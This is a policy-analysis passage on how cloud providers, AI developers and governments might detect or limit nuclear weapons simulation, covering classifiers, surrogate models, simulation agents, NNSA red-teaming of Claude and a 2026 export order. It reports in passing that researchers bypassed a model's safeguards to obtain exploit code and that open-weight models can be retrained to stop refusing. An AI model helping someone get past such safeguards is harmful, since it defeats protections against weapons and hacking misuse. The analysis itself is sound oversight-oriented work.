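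These results are impressive, but they mostly measure how well a system recognises programs it has seen before. A weapons laboratory's own program would not be in anyone's training data, so a classifier could at best label it "other". That label would be common on a commercial cloud, where many customers write their own software. Also, almost nobody was trying to fool the researchers. Someone with a reason to hide could change how a program behaves, though this would make it somewhat slower, and the published accuracy figures don't cover that case.

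Training a leading AI model is easier to notice than running a simulation on a few hundred chips. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could help regulate advanced AI, partly because this training takes so much computing.

### The same program with a different object

Even if the classifier worked perfectly and identified a customer's program as a well-known hydrocode, which computes how materials deform under extreme pressure, the provider would know little about the customer's purpose. The customer could be studying a meteorite crater, a spacecraft's debris shield, an artillery shell or part of a nuclear weapon. By contrast, identifying a cryptocurrency-mining program on a university's computer is enough to establish a violation, because the mining itself breaks the rules.

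The program is the same in each case, but the user gives it different shapes, materials and starting conditions. Network traffic depends mainly on how the program divides its cells among processors, so two very different objects with similar numbers of cells can produce nearly the same traffic pattern. Power use may vary with the materials and the length of the run, but it also varies among problems unrelated to weapons. Training a classifier would require examples of weapons calculations, which the governments that have them keep secret.

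Simulations of a nuclear explosion's effects are even harder to recognise, because they may differ from a climate model of forest fires or a study of a gas explosion by only a few numbers in a file.

A provider could settle some of these questions by reading the input, but customers have good reasons to object. A car company's crash model describes a car that it hasn't announced, and an oil company's seismic data may have cost millions to collect. Some newer processors also keep data encrypted while they work on it, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Banks and hospitals want this protection so they can rent computers without having to trust the provider, but it would hide a weapon model equally well.

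The provider's staff would also have to recognize suspicious inputs. Guards in the 1980s could watch for anything other than weather forecasting on the Cray in Delhi, but staff at a general cloud company would need a description of what to look for. A detailed description would probably contain Restricted Data, the American category for nuclear weapons secrets, so most of the staff couldn't legally see it.

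### Checking customers and keeping records

A cloud provider can check a customer's identity without understanding the customer's work. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, record details such as names, addresses, payment methods and IP addresses, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalising the proposal. The November rule requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, but only in connection with the listed countries.

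Identity checks work best against an organisation that uses its own name, as the Russian weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 did when it bought American computers. They would be less useful against a front company, a professor who does some weapons work, or a buyer that adopts another name, as the Chinese university that built Tianhe-2 did.

Terms of use cost almost nothing, but they don't detect violations by themselves. A contract can forbid weapons work and require the customer to describe its project. A false description gives the provider grounds to close the account and may help prosecutors show that the customer lied.

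Logs record which account used which machines, when, and how much data went in and out. They rarely show what a program was simulating, but if an informant or an intelligence service later names a customer, investigators can use them to find out how much computing the customer used, who paid, and which other accounts behaved the same way. Buyers of American supercomputers had to accept safeguard plans that required them to keep logs for two years. Keeping logs of large rentals for a similar period would be reasonable, and would reveal much less about an honest customer than reading its files would.

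Of these measures, only inspection could show what a program was modelling. It is also the most expensive and intrusive, so a provider can inspect only a tiny share of jobs and needs a way to choose them.

### How many alarms would be false

Choosing jobs by automatic classification would produce mostly false alarms if weapons simulations are as rare as they probably are. Suppose a provider runs a million scientific jobs a year, of which ten are weapons simulations, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of the simulations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other jobs. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms a year to catch nine or ten simulations. No published system comes close to this accuracy, since the studies above measured how well a classifier recognises programs, which is much easier.

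The classifier would catch 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 weapons simulations on average. It would also flag 999,990 × 0.01, or about 10,000, innocent jobs. The chance that a flagged job is a weapons simulation is therefore:

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.00095

That is about one in a thousand. If an expert needed an hour for each alarm, checking them all would take about 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five or six people. A large cloud company could afford that, but it would have more trouble explaining to thousands of customers a year why a stranger had been reading their files. The expert would also need to recognise a weapon model on sight.

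Identity checks can raise the share of alarms that are real. Suppose the provider screens only customers with some other sign of risk, such as hidden ownership or a link to a defence institute, and that these customers account for 2,000 jobs, including eight of the ten weapons simulations. The same classifier would catch an average of 7.6 weapons simulations (8 × 0.95) and flag about 20 innocent jobs. More than a quarter of the alarms would be real, and an expert could check them all in a few days.

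The improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the risky group contains most of the weapons simulations. If the weapons institute rents through a respectable engineering company, the provider will leave that company out of the group and never run the classifier on its jobs. Choosing customers by nationality would also put many ordinary Chinese or Iranian scientists under suspicion, and the gain would be small if most weapons work takes place on government machines.

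Identity checks and logs for large rentals therefore seem worthwhile, as does inspection of the few customers who have already drawn attention for other reasons. Routine monitoring of what every customer computes does not seem worthwhile. Governments could also ask providers to apply the checks to rentals with a lot of 64-bit computing power, which a TPP threshold measures badly. A weapons laboratory could still split its work among providers or use its own computers, but a provider with good records could at least answer later questions about its customers.

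## 2023 to 2026: AI models that write, run or replace simulations

A customer who rents a fast computer still needs a program and someone who knows how to use it. AI is making both easier to get. Some machine-learning models imitate a simulation with little computing power, AI agents set up and run existing programs, and coding models write new ones. These changes weaken different controls and have led governments and AI companies to put limits on the AI models.

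### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a machine-learning model that reproduces a simulation's results with far less computation than running the simulation. Developers run the full simulation many times, then train the model to predict the results from the inputs. The trained model can estimate the result of a new case without calculating every small time step.

Weather forecasting gives an idea of how much energy AI models can save. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing AI forecasts alongside those from its physics-based program. The centre says the AI model was up to 20 per cent better on some measures and used about a thousandth as much energy per forecast. But the centre needed both the physics-based program and observations to build the AI model, which learned from decades of past weather that the centre had reconstructed by combining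 the two.

Surrogates are much less reliable on cases unlike their training data. Spencer Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained one, ACE2-SOM (2025), on climate simulations with several fixed levels of carbon dioxide. It did well at a steady level that was not in its training data. When the researchers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the simulated climate changed unrealistically fast and violated conservation of energy. Surrogates learn only what results usually look like, so they can make errors that hydrocodes avoid by applying the conservation laws to every cell at every step.

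Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested the same weakness in 2025 by removing all the strongest tropical storms from a weather model's training data. The model still forecast ordinary weather about as well, but it could not accurately forecast the most violent storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model forecast that ocean's strong storms somewhat better, because its training data still included similar storms from other oceans.

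For weapons, this means surrogates mainly help people who already have a good simulation. A laboratory with tested programs could examine many more cases, and a civil defence agency could use an office computer to estimate the damage from thousands of possible explosions. A state without such programs has nothing to train a surrogate on. But surrogates create a new kind of secret to guard, because a thief who stole a small file trained on a secret program's results could get some of the program's value without the program or a supercomputer.

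### Agents that run existing programs

An AI agent can take a request in ordinary language, write the input files for a simulation program, run it, read any error messages and try again. Most published tests use OpenFOAM, a free program for simulating the flow of liquids and gases. Yuxuan Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that their system, MetaOpenFOAM 2.0, passed 86.9 per cent of its tests, at an average cost of 15 cents per test. Their previous version had passed none of them. Later that year, Ling Yue and colleagues reported that their system, Foam-Agent, succeeded on 88.2 per cent of 110 tasks. They used a language model from 2024, so agents built on current models would probably do better.

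These scores mostly show that the program ran and produced the requested kind of output. The answer can still be wrong, because a simulation with the wrong boundary conditions can finish without an error message. Agents therefore reduce the need for people who know a program's commands much more than they reduce the need for people who can recognise a wrong result.

The established nuclear powers have the secret programs and test results that make weapons simulations credible. In June 2026 NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, announced a cloud system for secret Restricted Data, which it set up with Amazon. Staff at its laboratories and factories will use the system for simulation, among other things, and for the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. An agent on that system could work with the secret programs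 and test results, which are not available to an agent on a public website.

### AI-written simulation code

Coding models have made it much faster to rewrite a large program. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervised the work.

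A rewrite is easier to check than a new program, because programmers can run both versions and compare the results. Scientific programs are harder to check than a tool like Bun, because a small mistake may change an answer by a few per cent without causing a crash. Akash Dhruv and Anshu Dubey of Argonne National Laboratory used AI to translate parts of an old program that simulates particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. They concluded in 2025 that people still had to check the work, because nobody could guarantee that the model's output was correct.

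Controls on finished programs are only useful if writing a replacement is slow and expensive. The American government can refuse someone a copy of MCNP, the Los Alamos particle-transport program, but the applicant may now be able to have an AI model write a similar program from published physics or extend OpenMC, an open-source counterpart. The munitions list covers tools that simulate nuclear effects, but anyone who can describe a simple one can now have an AI model write it. Using AI to translate code also makes it easier to move a program to different hardware, which helps a buyer who cannot get the machine it was written for.

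The new program would lack MCNP's long record of comparison with experiments. Its results could be checked against MCNP's, but a user who had MCNP would have little need for the new program. The controls have therefore lost most of their effect on simple software, but much less of their effect on programs whose value comes from secret measurements.

### What AI does not supply

AI might help a state design or run plants that enrich uranium or produce plutonium, but a first bomb still needs the material itself.

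AI also cannot supply measurements from past nuclear explosions. A model can estimate a missing measurement, but the estimate comes from the data and theory the model already has, so it isn't an independent check on them. Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which shows that the equations describe the real world well enough. AI can do much of the verification, but validation needs experiments.

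Experts disagree about how much the remaining help matters. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that language models could replace some of the skilled staff traditionally needed to design and hide a bomb. They are particularly concerned about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how normally learned by working with experts. In their worst case, leading models could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years.

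They compare two scores, one for a state's ability to hide a weapons programme and one for the world's ability to detect it. They set the first at 20 and the second at 50, so detection starts 30 points ahead. The ability to hide then rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly as the technology matures. Detection improves in jumps, because governments have usually invested in it after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If the ability to hide quadrupled to 80 before detection improved, it would be 30 points ahead.

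The researchers assumed the scores rather than measuring them, and they say that the model is a way to structure the argument, not a forecast. It shows why the timing of investment in detection matters, but its result depends on how fast AI makes nuclear programmes easier to hide, and nobody has good data on that.

Allison and Herzog also discuss Montgomery's opposing view that states may struggle to bring new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Complexity, missing know-how and weak institutions slowed earlier programmes, even when governments had bought good equipment. They answer that AI is different because so many people already use it at work. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military's drone force.

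The comparison supports the claim that states will adopt AI easily, but a racing drone was already close to being a weapon, whereas an AI model that explains nuclear engineering is far from a working enrichment plant. Montgomery's doubts seem well founded for producing bomb material but are weaker for calculations, where agents and coding models already do work that used to require specialists. AI is therefore likely to be most useful to a state that has the material and some data but too few programmers, and of very little use to a terrorist group that has neither the material nor the data.

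### The classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA

AI companies can see what their customers ask for in plain language, which cloud providers usually can't. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, much as a spam filter detects junk email.

Anthropic had been working with NNSA since 2024. For a year, the agency's staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment, meaning they tried to get it to give dangerous answers. They then listed signs that distinguish possible weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a secrecy level that let it share the list with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier.

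Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA could not reveal secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic instead generated more than 300 artificial prompts from examples that the agency supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic improved it and repeated the process.

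The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. These figures also reveal roughly how many of the prompts were harmful. If *h* is the harmful share, then:

0.948 × *h* + 1 × (1 − *h*) = 0.962

This gives *h* ≈ 0.73, so nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real conversations. A test of 300 prompts would have contained only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4 per cent, by the usual rule of thumb that the 95 per cent confidence limit is three divided by the number of trials. The test was therefore too small to show that the classifier would not flag harmless questions from students and reactor engineers.

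In use, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that only concerned current events during a period of news about the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is mildly encouraging, but the prompts were deliberately alarming, and the company has published no detection rate for real users who were trying to hide their purpose.

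At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on only a share of Claude's traffic, as an experiment. The classifier is meant to allow questions about coursework, power stations and radiotherapy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the goal as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

The hardest cases are requests that never mention a weapon. A user can ask for help with a general program for simulating metal under high pressure, then privately specify the object to simulate. Cloud providers have the same difficulty with hydrocodes, although an AI company can at least use the conversation to judge the user's purpose.

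### How other developers test for nuclear risk

Other developers have given nuclear weapons less separate attention than biological ones. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the categories it formally tracks and into a group for further research. Google DeepMind tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level at which it would give people with limited resources serious help towards mass harm. Meta's February 2025 framework covers chemical and biological weapons but has no nuclear category.

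One reason may be that bomb material remains so hard to get. Another is that a company can't properly grade a model's answers when the correct ones are secret. In its December 2024 safety report on the o1 model, OpenAI said it had asked the model multiple-choice questions about nuclear and radiological subjects without using any secret information, which limited what it could assess. A full assessment would require the Energy Department's help.

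Unclassified tests can measure how well a model answers questions about reactors or neutron physics. But a high score mostly shows that the model would be good at nuclear engineering, a skill developers want it to have. Only people with access to weapons data can tell whether a confident answer about a weapon is correct, and if they explain an error to the company, they may reveal classified information.

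The practical solution is for government specialists to test the model on a secure system and give the company only general findings or a list of warning signs, as NNSA did. In October 2024 President Biden ordered the agency to develop a way to test models quickly for nuclear risks, using both secret and open tests. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* promised government testers wider access to the company's most capable models, and to their safeguards, before release.

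Anthropic does not publish NNSA's findings, so outsiders have to take the results on trust. They cannot compare Anthropic's models with a competitor's or tell whether newer models are getting more dangerous. NNSA is a customer for AI as well as a tester of it. Axios reported that its partnership with Anthropic had also been about using Claude safely in top secret settings. Independent scientists with security clearances could review the tests and publish a short, unclassified judgment of how thorough they were. This would reveal little and would improve on the present arrangement.

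### Models that anyone can download

All these safeguards depend on the company running the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a user who has them can run the model privately. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Developers can't see the conversations, attach a classifier or withdraw the model, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

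Developers can still act before they release a model. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it had removed some material on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from the training data. It also retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, but only in biology and computer hacking, so the exercise provides little evidence about nuclear risk. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering dangerous biology out of the training data made small models resist up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material. The models could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

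Filtering would probably work less well for nuclear simulation. A developer can remove documents about weapons from the training data, but the equations for shock waves and neutrons are also in textbooks on meteorites and reactors. A model trained without those textbooks would be poor at helping many engineers.

The United States briefly had a rule on exporting AI model weights. On 13 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration announced worldwide controls on advanced chips and the weights of certain closed AI models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the entry for weights, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Models with published weights were exempt.

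The threshold could also rise. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. This made sense, since there is little point in controlling a model weaker than one anybody can download. But it meant that foreign companies could loosen an American control by publishing their models. A developer unsure about its model could rely on technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department.

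The rule would not have touched most surrogate models. The European weather centre trained an early version of its forecasting model in about a week on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. Each chip can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a week has 604,800 seconds:

64 × 312 trillion × 604,800 ≈ 1.2 × 10²²

That is less than 1/8,000 of the threshold. The officials were targeting general-purpose models, which might help with many kinds of weapons, not a small model that imitates one simulation.

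Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed it in the same document that restricted chips for data centres with Chinese customers. The bureau noted that it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster confirms that the bureau also removed the entry for model weights.

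Its repeal probably made little difference to nuclear simulation. A licence requirement could have kept an American company from sending a leading model's weights to a foreign data centre, but the best published models were exempt, and licensing would not have prevented theft. Sherman (2026) argues more generally, in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, that controls on software and data have worked far less well than those on physical goods. Any new attempt to control weights may also conflict with the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and proposes including free-speech protections in any licensing system.

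### Can a model's answer be Restricted Data?

The Atomic Energy Act does not limit Restricted Data to information that a person wrote. Under a literal reading of the Act, a correct design detail that is still secret would be Restricted Data as soon as a model produced it, even if the model had been trained only on public documents.

The Energy Department believes it can classify information that private people produce without government money. In 2001 it did so for parts of an Australian company's laser process for enriching uranium. That decision concerned a known company and a known process. No court appears to have decided whether the same reasoning applies to text from an AI model, and the *Progressive* case did not settle the wider question of private work.

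The act's main criminal penalties for passing on Restricted Data apply only to those who intend to harm the United States or help another country, or have reason to believe that this will happen. A model cannot be prosecuted. Its developer could say that the company neither wanted nor recognised the answer, though that would be less convincing if the government had warned the company about a particular weakness. A user who asked for the information on behalf of a foreign weapons programme would be much easier to charge.

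Language models also invent things, and it is unclear whether a detailed but wrong description of a weapon counts as data about weapons at all. Neither the user nor the company could find out by asking, because officials with access to secrets generally refuse to confirm or deny such claims. Anthropic keeps customers' conversations with its Fable model for 30 days to study misuse. If one of them contained Restricted Data, the company would unknowingly be storing a nuclear secret on computers not approved for the purpose.

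If an American company's model writes a user in Brazil a program that estimates the effects of a nuclear explosion, the program appears to fall under the munitions list in U.S. export law. Treating the company as an arms exporter for this would be strange, and no known case has done so, but the text of the list gives little basis for exempting it.

### The order on Claude Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the American government tried to control access to AI models directly. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations that defend computer systems. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to both, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive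 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government was worried about hacking, not nuclear weapons. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found they could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is correct, the order withheld very little from foreign hackers while taking a widely used product away from everyone else.

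On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed this, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Tightening a nuclear classifier in the same way would presumably block more harmless requests from reactor engineers.

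Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip companies about customers who may be working on weapons of mass destruction. This one was unusual because it covered every foreigner in the world.

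The legal grounds were also unusual, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had been used before to limit access to a model worldwide. The order also departed from the department's opinions on cloud computing.

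Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a model's answer "releases" controlled technology. A user sees the answer but never the weights or source code. The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on many of its answers, a practice known as distillation. The essay responds that people can also work backwards from a compiled program to something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat showing someone the compiled program as a release.

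Under another theory, which the essay attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory fits nuclear weapons better than the June order, which covered whole models and named no such items. A department relying on it would have to show what a particular answer contained, so it would be more useful for punishing a leak than for preventing one.

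One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The November rule on data centres did not settle whether it had, because the rule requires licences for chips, not for conversations with a model. The underlying problem, according to Tech Policy Press, is that people abroad can use the weights while the weights stay in the United States.

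Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer would know whether its models were affected. Officials could probably do this for hacking with public tests, but for nuclear weapons, a description precise enough to be useful might itself be secret. NNSA's list of warning signs comes closest to solving this so far. Companies can use the list without learning the secrets it protects, but they have to trust that NNSA has included the right signs.
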